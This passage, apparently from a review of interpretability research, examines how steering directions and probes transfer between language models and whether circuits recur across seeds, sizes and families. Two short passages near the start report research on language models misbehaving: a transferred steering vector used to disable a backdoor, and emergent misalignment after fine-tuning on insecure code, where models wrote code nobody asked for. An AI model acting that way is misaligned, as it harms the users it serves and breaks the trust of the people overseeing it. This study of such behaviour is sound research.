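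Coverage also explains an early success. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters, for purposes such as disabling a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). They trained each map on the task's own data, which already covered the right region.

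Poor coverage in the text used to fit the map probably also explains a failure between two closely related models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) carried steering directions for individual languages from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. For Bulgarian, the smaller model's own direction succeeded 31% of the time and the carried one 1%. For Czech, the rates were 42% and 2%. Transfer was better for languages that are more common in web text, as we would expect if the map's text contained little Bulgarian. But the models may also represent rare languages less consistently, and telling the two explanations apart would require a map fitted on Bulgarian text.

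### Disagreements that it doesn't explain

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found large effects that were not specific to the carried direction. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each from a different family, on examples of insecure code. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, or bad behaviour on requests unrelated to the examples. Syed then counted how many of 115 prompts led a model to write code that nobody had asked for. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction lowered the count by 21 to 51. Subtracting a direction carried from another family had almost no effect in six of the 12 ordered pairs and lowered the count by 13 to 46 in the other six. In all six pairs where the count fell, however, a random direction of the same length lowered it by at least half as much.

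Here, almost any direction produced a strong effect. Poor coverage alone would not explain this, because it shrinks a carried direction towards zero, which should weaken the effect. It may still have contributed, since Syed appears to have fitted each map on activations from only those 115 prompts.

The length of the carried directions is a more likely explanation for their effect. When Syed matched random directions to the length of a model's own misalignment direction, they did almost nothing in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, the three models in which the carried directions later had an effect. When the random directions had the length of a carried direction, they changed these models' behaviour a lot. The carried directions were therefore probably long enough to disrupt the target whichever way they pointed. The typical size of activations varies enormously between families, and Syed's procedure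 has no rescaling step. If length does explain the effect, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the four families share a misalignment direction. Repeating it at a strength calibrated for each target would provide better evidence.

The effect of model size on transfer is also disputed. Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, carried concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, transfer worked for most concepts in larger models and weakened below about 1.7 billion parameters. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that, overall, carried directions had the desired effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for a baseline, and that the advantage was not statistically significant ($p = 0.14$). With only five models in the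 study, the evidence for a threshold at 1.7 billion comes from very few models on either side of it.

The ARC results from the smallest source models are consistent with Agarwal's, but TruthfulQA showed no such weakness. Coverage could explain a size effect if small models' activations vary along fewer of the relevant directions. It's at least as plausible that small models have worse directions, which no choice of text for the map would fix.

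### Reading and steering

Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations. Sadeghi and Becker tested both reading and steering, for truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral passages from Wikipedia. To avoid Syed's problem, they compared steering directions at strengths that changed the target model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

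Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance performance. Carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this difference comes from the scale used to score the probes. The native probes were nearly perfect, and near the ceiling a probe can lose much of its ability to separate two classes before its score falls much. On a scale without a ceiling, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of native performance and did better than the steering directions in nine of the 12 comparisons. The comparisons also involve only three models, so the finding that probes transfer better than steering directions is so far a tendency in one small suite.

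Some of the loss in steering may occur because the text used to fit the maps didn't cover truthfulness and sentiment well. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. If poor coverage is part of the cause, adding unlabeled answers and reviews to the fitting text should bring the carried steering directions closer to the native ones, but nobody has tested this on these models.

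In Gemma 3, the plain difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews is a poor probe. It ranks a random positive review above a random negative one only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe that also adjusts for the variation within each class does so at least 96% of the time. This bears directly on the 11-model study because all of Armstrong and colleagues' tools are plain differences of averages. Their sentiment version worked well in all three Gemma 2 models, with accuracies of 94% to 96%. It might also work in Gemma 3 under their procedure, since they scaled activations to unit length and used different layers and reviews. If it didn't, there would be almost no native effect to recover, and Gemma 3 could fail as a target for a reason that has little to do with whether it represents sentiment.

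## Circuits across seeds and sizes of one suite

Two models' circuits can implement the same algorithm with different components in different layers. The clearest tests of this keep the training recipe fixed and vary only the seed or the size. In these tests, models usually learn the same algorithm at the same stage of training but implement it with different components.

### One algorithm, many circuits

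In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks small enough to analyse in full. Each network received two elements of a mathematical group (a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third) and had to predict the result. The suite covered seven groups and two architectures (a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer), with four seeds for each pairing of group and architecture.

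One of these groups is the numbers 0 to 112, with addition that starts again at 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. A network can add such numbers by treating them as rotations. It picks a frequency $j$ and, for inputs $a$ and $b$, does the following:

1. It turns $a$ and $b$ into rotations by the angles $2\pi ja/113$ and $2\pi jb/113$.
2. It combines the two rotations into one rotation by $2\pi j(a+b)/113$.
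3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $2\cos\left(2\pi j(a+b-c)/113\right)$.

The score reaches its maximum of 2 only for the correct answer. Because 113 is prime, this is true for every frequency from 1 to 56 (higher ones duplicate these). But with any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 1.997, only just below the maximum. The networks therefore add the scores from several frequencies, since a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on the others.

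All the networks for this group used rotations, but they chose different frequencies. These are the choices of the four transformers:

| Seed | Frequencies, in the order learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 appears in two networks, and one learned it third while the other learned it second. The simpler networks used 10 to 15 frequencies each, and no frequency appears in all four. In both architectures, the overlap between seeds is about what random choice would produce.

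We should expect the choice of frequencies to be random. Multiplying every number by a nonzero constant (modulo 113) preserves addition but permutes the frequencies. Because the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, no frequency suits the task better than another. The differences in the table are therefore weak evidence against universality, as are differences in how attention heads are numbered.

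A better test is the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Rotations are one example of a *representation*, which is a way of writing a group's elements as matrices so that multiplying the matrices combines the elements. The rearrangement group has several representations that are not interchangeable. Across 50 seeds of the simpler network, Chughtai and colleagues found that the "sign" and "standard" representations were the most common. Three others were less common, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Two of the four transformers learned the standard representation, and the other two learned a close relative called "sign-standard".

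Networks learn some representations more often than others, although Chughtai and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a likely reason the standard representation is more common than sign-standard, even though both use matrices of the same size. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, compared with 100 for sign-standard. Ranking the representations by this kind of requirement gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. A universality claim can therefore be about probabilities, such as "most networks trained this way learn the standard representation", but supporting it takes many seeds.

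### How much of the algorithm is shared

The 2023 analysis did not explain exactly how the hidden layer multiplies two matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) then studied the same task and argued for a different algorithm. Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation that combines the two accounts and tested it on 100 networks that differed only in their random initialization.

Their test uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealised version of the network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated the most its scores could differ from the real network's. If the correct answer wins in the idealised network by more than this amount, the real network must also get it right. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, although the networks' actual accuracy was essentially perfect.

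A guarantee can fail because the bounds are too loose, even if the explanation is right. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that 45 of the networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. All 100 networks still had the broader properties that the two earlier studies described.

These networks all use representations of the group, but only 55% fit the more detailed account, so whether they share an algorithm depends on how precisely one describes it. Someone who had trained only one network would have had a 55% chance of getting one that fits, and could not have known from it that many others don't.

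### Circuits in Pythia during training

Nobody can list the possible circuits in a language model in advance, so Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They followed the circuits through training using each model's 154 checkpoints, and also measured the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

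They chose four tasks that small models can do. One was the task with the sentences about Mary and John. In the others, a model had to choose a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, or an end year for a war that is later than its start year. The search for a circuit had three steps:

1. Pair each sentence with an altered one that calls for a different answer, for example by swapping the names.
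2. Use gradients to estimate how much each connection in the model matters, meaning how much performance would suffer if the connection carried its activation from the altered sentence.
3. Find the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carry activations from the altered sentence.

Gradients make the search affordable but are less accurate than replacing activations one at a time.

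Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

The attention heads that performed a task could change later in training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" until near the end of training, when a head in a different layer took over. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

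To check whether the algorithm stayed the same too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit for Mary and John in the finished Pythia-160M:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while other heads lower the score of "John".

They then measured how much each step mattered at checkpoints of models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they divided the effect of disabling its heads by the effect of disabling every component that could have had the same influence. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even while individual heads changed roles.

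This is good evidence that the main steps persist through training and recur across sizes. But a share of 50% leaves the other half to other components, so the larger models may do more than these steps. They also use heads that detect duplicate tokens, which are missing from the circuit in Pythia-160M. With one run per size, Tigges and colleagues couldn't tell whether this difference came from size or from chance variation between runs. The nine additional runs of Pythia-160M released since then could be used to check.

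The additional runs have helped explain the timing. The original Pythia models all read the same text in the same order, so a particular stretch of text could have triggered the learning. Van der Wal and colleagues varied both the initial parameters and how documents were packed into training sequences, and performance still began to improve around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. They also trained classifiers on the models' activations for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech. The classifiers' scores followed similar paths in every seed, rising rapidly between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

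### Same time, different layer

Trott used these additional runs to study a single mechanism, heads that attend to the previous token. The suite consisted of nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), or 36 models. Trott ran 16 checkpoints of each on sentences from ten English stories. If $a_t$ is the share of its attention that a head at token $t$ gives to the token just before, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is the average

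$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \cdots + a_n}{n-1}.$$

A head with a score of 0.8 puts an average of 80% of its attention on the previous token. Trott tracked the highest score of any head in each model.

The score rose sharply around step 1,000 in models of all four sizes. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores. Trott also correlated the curves of each pair of models, and the correlation averaged 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

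These correlations show that the heads form at about the same stage, but they are too coarse to show small differences in timing. All the curves start low, rise once and then stay high, and 11 of the 16 checkpoints come before step 1,000. Two idealised curves that jumped from 0 to 1 one checkpoint apart would still have a correlation of 0.86.

Larger models had a slightly earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. Part of the difference in peaks may come from taking the highest score in each model, because the largest model has 384 heads and the smallest has 24. The highest of 384 scores would tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads in both models were equally specialised.

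The position of the previous-token heads was much less consistent across models. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, these heads showed only a weak tendency to be near the middle of the network. Trott didn't test what the heads contribute to predictions, so the experiment establishes that the models share an attention pattern and its timing, but not that the heads have the same function.

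#### Finding the right meaning of a word

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads that help a model identify the meaning of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", for example, the adjective shows whether "lamb" means the meat or the animal. The researchers looked for heads that attend from the noun to the adjective, and compared the model's representations of the noun with people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

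In the nine additional seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the adjective rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher who found the head in layer 3 of one model and checked only that layer in the others would have missed it about half the time.

The result resembles Trott's, but the two are not independent. Both come from the same nine models, and the adjective always comes immediately before the noun, so a previous-token head would score well on both tests. The original Pythia-14M has such a head. When Rivière and Trott changed the text to "friendly sort of lamb", one of its two main heads attended to "of" instead of "friendly", while the other still attended to the adjective.

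Disabling the attention of these two heads reduced the model's agreement with the human ratings more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. In Pythia-410M, disabling six selected heads had a much smaller effect. Rivière and Trott didn't repeat this test on the additional seeds, so it is unknown whether the heads in layer 4 have the same function in those models.

They say the seeds were trained on the same sequence of tokens, but the seeds also differ in how the documents were packed. The difference in layer could therefore come from the initial parameters, the order of the data, or both.

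### Agreement between seeds depends on the recipe

Pythia shows how similar replicates are under one training recipe. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this similarity changes with the recipe. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style transformers: 24 with two, four or eight layers, trained 50 times each, and two versions of GPT-2 Small, trained five times each.

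One study compared attention heads across runs by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on 100 prompts. It matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of each other run, then averaged the similarities over those runs. In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models.

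The early layers may be less reproducible than these scores suggest. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another more than heads within a middle layer. If all the heads in a layer are similar, any of them will be a good match. The scores also lack a null baseline, and some similarity is automatic because the first token can attend only to itself in every head. This automatic similarity matters most in short prompts, which may partly explain why the scores fell as the prompts got longer.

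These problems affect the comparison between training procedures less. Bali and colleagues trained half the configurations with Adam, a standard optimiser, and the other half with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In the deeper models, AdamW clearly raised the similarity between seeds but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. So agreement between seeds depends partly on the training procedure, and a figure from one suite may not apply to another.

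They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it, which would fit the finding that models keep an algorithm while its components change. But they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity of attention patterns, and the two scales aren't comparable. They didn't correct the CKA scores for chance either.

### What 36 models from one recipe can establish

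A set of seed replicates is closer to a random sample of the runs that the recipe could produce than a collection of public models is, so the calculation for perfect results applies fairly well. If all nine seeds of one size have a mechanism, up to 28% of further runs at that size could still lack it, at 95% confidence. If all 36 models have it and the sizes can be pooled, the limit falls to 8%.

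These limits apply only to other models trained with the same recipe. All 36 models were trained on the Pile and share the same tokenizer, basic design, batch size and number of training steps. A mechanism caused by one of these choices would appear in all 36 models just as reliably as a mechanism that every language model needs. For example, previous-token heads might be less useful with a tokenizer that rarely splits words.

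The 36 models therefore count as one observation for a claim about training recipes in general. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, they are equivalent to 1.24 independent models.

Every Pythia run uses about 2 million tokens per step, so the suite can't show whether the timing of a mechanism's formation depends on the number of steps or the amount of text. The runs also share a learning-rate schedule, which could influence the timing. Induction heads formed after a similar number of tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models, which came from another developer, and this provides some support from outside the suite.

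Results about size can also be specific to the suite. *TokenPrint* found changes with size in Qwen3 and Gemma 2 that were absent in Pythia, so finding no change across Pythia's sizes is weak evidence that size doesn't matter in other suites. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results are specific to Pythia. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms than the simple tasks they tested.

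### Why start with a narrow suite

Trott defends the narrow suite as a sensible first test. If interpretability findings generalise at all, they should generalise between models that differ only in seed or size. A finding that fails even there is unlikely to hold across families, where the data, tokenizer and design also change. Testing seeds first can save researchers a broader comparison.

This seems right, provided that researchers check which part of the finding failed. The claim "the head is in layer 3" fails across the seeds of Pythia-14M, but "a head near the middle attends to the previous token" may still hold. The networks that add numbers all use rotations, though at different frequencies. In both cases, it is better to replace the failed claim with a more general one, which researchers can then test on other model families.

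If a circuit often fails to form in one set of seeds, that refutes the claim that all models have it. But the circuit might still form reliably under another training recipe, as the difference between Adam and AdamW suggests, or in larger models. Pythia can't be used to test this across seeds in larger models, because its additional seeds stop at 410 million parameters. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten seeds of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints were not public.

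## Circuits that differ between model families

Pythia models trained with the same recipe tend to learn the same steps but carry them out with different heads. Comparisons between families have found larger differences, including one family that seems to use attention for something other families do in their MLP blocks. These differences are counterexamples to universality only if the models themselves compute differently, because the circuit researchers find also depends on their search method and prompts. They can find quite different circuits for the same task even in a single model.

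### Where models recall facts

To continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model has to recall something it learned in training. Earlier work on GPT-style models located this recall mainly in early MLP layers, at the last token of the subject ("Tower"). Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with a method called causal tracing:

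1. Run the prompt normally and record the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, which makes the correct answer less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original output of one attention or MLP block. The rise in the probability of the correct answer measures how much that block contributes.

The paper averages its results over 100 facts that the model could recall. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP blocks generally had the largest effects. In Qwen2.5 models, early attention blocks also had large effects, and the paper concludes that these attention blocks contribute more than the MLP blocks.

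The four DeepSeek models in the suite appear to confirm this, but three are distilled versions of Qwen2.5 models and the fourth is a distilled version of Llama 3.1. In the restoration test, the first three resemble Qwen and the fourth resembles Llama.

| Ancestry | Models tested | Main site of recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | Early MLP (also early attention in GPT-2 Large) |
| GPT-J | 1 | Early MLP |
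| Llama 3 | 3 Llama, 1 DeepSeek | Early MLP (early attention in Llama-3.2-3B on one test) |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 Qwen, 3 DeepSeek | Early attention, with a contribution from early MLP |

The DeepSeek models show that the pattern usually survives further training. They don't show that a second developer's models arrived at it independently.

#### Two tests that disagree

Choe and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, restoring the model's state at the subject but keeping the noisy activations in one type of block, in the layers where that block's effects were most concentrated. They then measured how much this reduced the benefit of restoration.

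| Model | Loss when attention stays noisy | Loss when MLP stays noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test, Qwen depends on its MLP blocks about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer fails. That is plausible, but it would also apply to GPT-2 XL, where the same intervention on attention removed 31%.

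They therefore ran a third test, setting the output of attention or MLP blocks to zero at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They counted how many of the model's 50 top output tokens were related to the subject, using Wikipedia passages as a guide. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, while the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model derived from Qwen gave inconsistent results. This test measures whether the model produces words associated with the subject, which is easier than giving the correct answer. For the Eiffel Tower, "iron" might count as well as "Paris".

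The difference remained when Choe and colleagues used only single-token subjects, so it did not come from subjects that span several tokens. MLP width, the number of attention heads and the type of attention also failed to separate the Qwen models from the others. Vocabulary size does separate them, at about 152,000 tokens for the Qwen-based models, 128,000 for Llama and 50,000 for GPT-2. But they doubt that it explains the difference, because Llama's vocabulary is closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's, while its recall is more like GPT-2's. They conclude that no single factor accounts for the pattern, yet they describe the difference as architectural. Qwen and Llama were also trained on different data, which could be just as important.

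### Three models and four tasks

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu selected small groups of attention heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages over the prompts, and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, Xu disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

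All three models have heads with the attention patterns researchers would expect for the sentences about Mary and John, but the models depend on these heads to very different degrees.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads attending to "Mary" | +7 | −17 | −18 |
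| Heads attending to "John" | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Accuracy exaggerates some of these differences. OLMoE gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" 99.6% of the time, but its accuracy is low because it often ranks a function word or punctuation mark above both names. The gap between the two names' scores is closer to what the task is meant to measure. When Xu disabled the heads attending to "John" in OLMoE, accuracy hardly changed, but the gap fell from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models.

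The heads attending to "Mary" also matter in Pythia, although disabling them alone slightly improved its accuracy. Disabling only the heads attending to "John" lowered accuracy by 33 points, while disabling both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer "John". Other heads can apparently compensate for the loss of one group but not both. Tigges and colleagues, who selected and disabled heads differently, had also found that name-mover heads mattered in Pythia models of several sizes.

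The clearest difference among the three models is that only Pythia relies on previous-token heads. However, Xu tested only one training run of each model. In an earlier experiment with six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model, which heads were induction heads varied with the seed. Nobody knows whether the type of head that matters most also varies between seeds at this scale.

In Xu's test, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name only 13% of the time and preferred it to the other name 57% of the time. Mueller and colleagues measured 92% and 100% for the same model on their version of the task. The discrepancy is unexplained, but its size suggests that the prompts or the scoring differ in some important way, which could affect the other models' results too.

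#### Comparing numbers

In another of Xu's tasks, a model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits greater than 32. All three models succeeded 99.6% of the time. Xu disabled the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the first year. Accuracy fell by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo, while disabling random heads had practically no effect.

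The difference is again smaller when measured by the score gap between later and earlier years, which fell by 1.98 from 5.0 in OLMo and by 2.33 from 4.8 in OLMoE. The selected heads therefore contribute in these models too, but the models still answer correctly without them.

Xu proposes that OLMoE relies on its previous-token heads to compare numbers, because disabling them lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, while disabling the heads selected for the task lowered it by 4.6. But Xu disabled eight previous-token heads and only five task-selected heads, and disabling the larger group reduced the score gap slightly less. These results are weak evidence that OLMoE uses a different mechanism.

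Xu disabled only attention heads, so the experiment also leaves out how the models compare years. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced a similar task in GPT-2 Medium and found that attention heads brought information about the first year to the end of the prompt, while late MLP blocks did most of the computation to find a later year. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE could therefore retrieve the year through different heads but compare the numbers in the same way.

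#### Sequences and bindings

Xu's results on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" seem to conflict with *Successor Heads* (2023), which found attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 that turn an item into the next one in a sequence. Those models had 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. In OLMoE, disabling Xu's five candidates for this role lowered accuracy by only 2 points. In OLMo, disabling the five candidates lowered accuracy by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, where disabling five random heads lowered it by an average of 58 points.

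However, a successor head is defined by what it writes to the residual stream, whereas Xu chose heads that attend to the current item. Pythia's top candidate put 91% of its attention on the item before the current one. Xu's selection may have missed some heads that do the incrementing, so it doesn't show that OLMoE lacks them.

The last task gives two people's cities and then asks for one of them. Pythia answers correctly only 49% of the time, so it is a poor model for studying the mechanism. Disabling five heads that seemed relevant raised its accuracy to 86%. In the other two models, previous-token heads mattered most. Disabling them lowered accuracy from 79% to 47% in OLMo and from 91% to 53% in OLMoE, a relative drop of about 41% in each. This is hard to reconcile with Xu's claim that no two of the 12 model-task combinations share both the most important group of heads and a comparable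 effect.

### Different circuits, same computation

Even a large difference between two circuits may come from the search that found them. Suppose two heads in a model both copy the correct token, and either is enough. A search that removes unnecessary connections one at a time can drop the first head because the second still copies the token, but it then has to keep the second. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse the choice, and the two circuits would have no copying head in common.

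*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in language models. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, after which the model had to produce the target. The researchers drew three samples of words from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four. To find each circuit, they removed connections whose removal changed the model's predictions by less than a set amount. They did this for five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

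The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger, but Pythia seems to use the same computation for rare and common words. The connections found only in one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. Circuits reduced to the connections that most bands shared kept at least 99% of their performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Exchanging internal activations between bands gave further evidence of a shared computation. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement had similar results.

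Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could find differences, because tests that never find any would also give this result. They trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct interventions showed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests detected the difference. In the Pythia experiment, the tests could still have missed an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. They also can't detect specialisation between token positions or between features inside one component.

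In many studies, researchers evaluate a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits may therefore both appear to explain a task because the evaluation restored much of the model around them.

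All these comparisons take place within one model. They show that a structural difference isn't enough to establish a different mechanism, but leave open whether Qwen and Llama recall facts in the same way. Researchers can't test this by running a Qwen circuit inside Llama, because the two models' components don't correspond. In other architectures, the components may not even be of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found an induction circuit in Mamba similar to a transformer's, although Mamba has no attention heads.

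### Search methods and levels of detail

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits depend on the search method. They used six tasks and five models: Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The five models therefore come from three independent families. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

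Two methods of estimating a component's importance gave very different circuits for the same task. One multiplies the change in the component's activation by a gradient. The other replaces the gradient with a rule for passing importance back from layer to layer. The two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

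The method also affects the balance between attention and MLP blocks. With the gradient method, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the two Gemma models' circuits, but at most 41% in Llama-3.2-3B. The other method produced circuits with a different composition, so these figures don't establish that Gemma uses MLP blocks where Llama uses attention. The tests of factual recall in Qwen also disagree, so a difference found with one of them may likewise depend on the method.

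Li and Subramani also asked whether a circuit is *consistent* across the prompts for a task and *specific* to that task.

| Units in the circuit | Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | Extra harm from disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 4% | 29.4 points |

The last column compares the accuracy lost by disabling a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by disabling other tasks' circuits. Both columns use the gradient method. Large components recur from prompt to prompt, but many tasks depend on the same ones, so if two families have similar circuits at this level, the similarity may be in general-purpose parts of the network. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but they vary so much between prompts that a mismatch between families would be unsurprising.

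### Several mechanisms behind one task

A single circuit can also mix two mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits by *faithfulness*, which is 1 if the circuit favors the correct answer as strongly as the full model does and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

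In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on box questions, and the box-question circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, and researchers could not have told from its high scores that it contained two mechanisms.

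The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts for four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. They did this in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of 136 pairs of variants:

- 43 had circuits that worked on each other's prompts,
- 86 had a circuit that worked on the other variant's prompts in one direction only,
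- 7 had circuits that failed in both directions.

About three-quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so these proportions don't describe tasks in general. They still show how much the choice of prompts can matter. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

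Two models from different families might have the same mechanisms but rely on different ones for a particular kind of prompt. A study that uses a single prompt template would then report a difference that might disappear with other wording. Circuits that combine several mechanisms could also hide a real difference between the models.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models directly. They call an algorithmic explanation of a model an *interpretation*. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Researchers can test for equivalence without writing down either interpretation.

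Since they can't examine every possible model that fits, Sun and Toneva generate a sample from each of the two models:

1. For models A and B, find the components that don't matter for the task. Alter these to make two versions of each model, which should still perform the task in the original way.
2. Ask whether one version of A is at least as similar to the other version of A as it is to a version of B. Score 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ask the corresponding question for B.
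3. Repeat this $n$ times and add up all the scores to get $s$.

The similarity depends on how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's, in both directions. The final score, called *congruity*, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If versions of A and B are indistinguishable, each answer is "yes" about half the time, so $s/n$ is about 1 and the congruity is close to 1. If every version is closer to its own model, both answers are always "yes", so $s/n = 2$ and the congruity is 0.

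Sun and Toneva first tested the method on a problem with known solutions. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 small transformers for each algorithm. Four algorithms sort the list, and two detect duplicates by counting. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score can also reflect partial similarity.

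They then applied it to the sentences about Mary and John, with 10 altered versions of each model. The average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one across the Pythia sizes.

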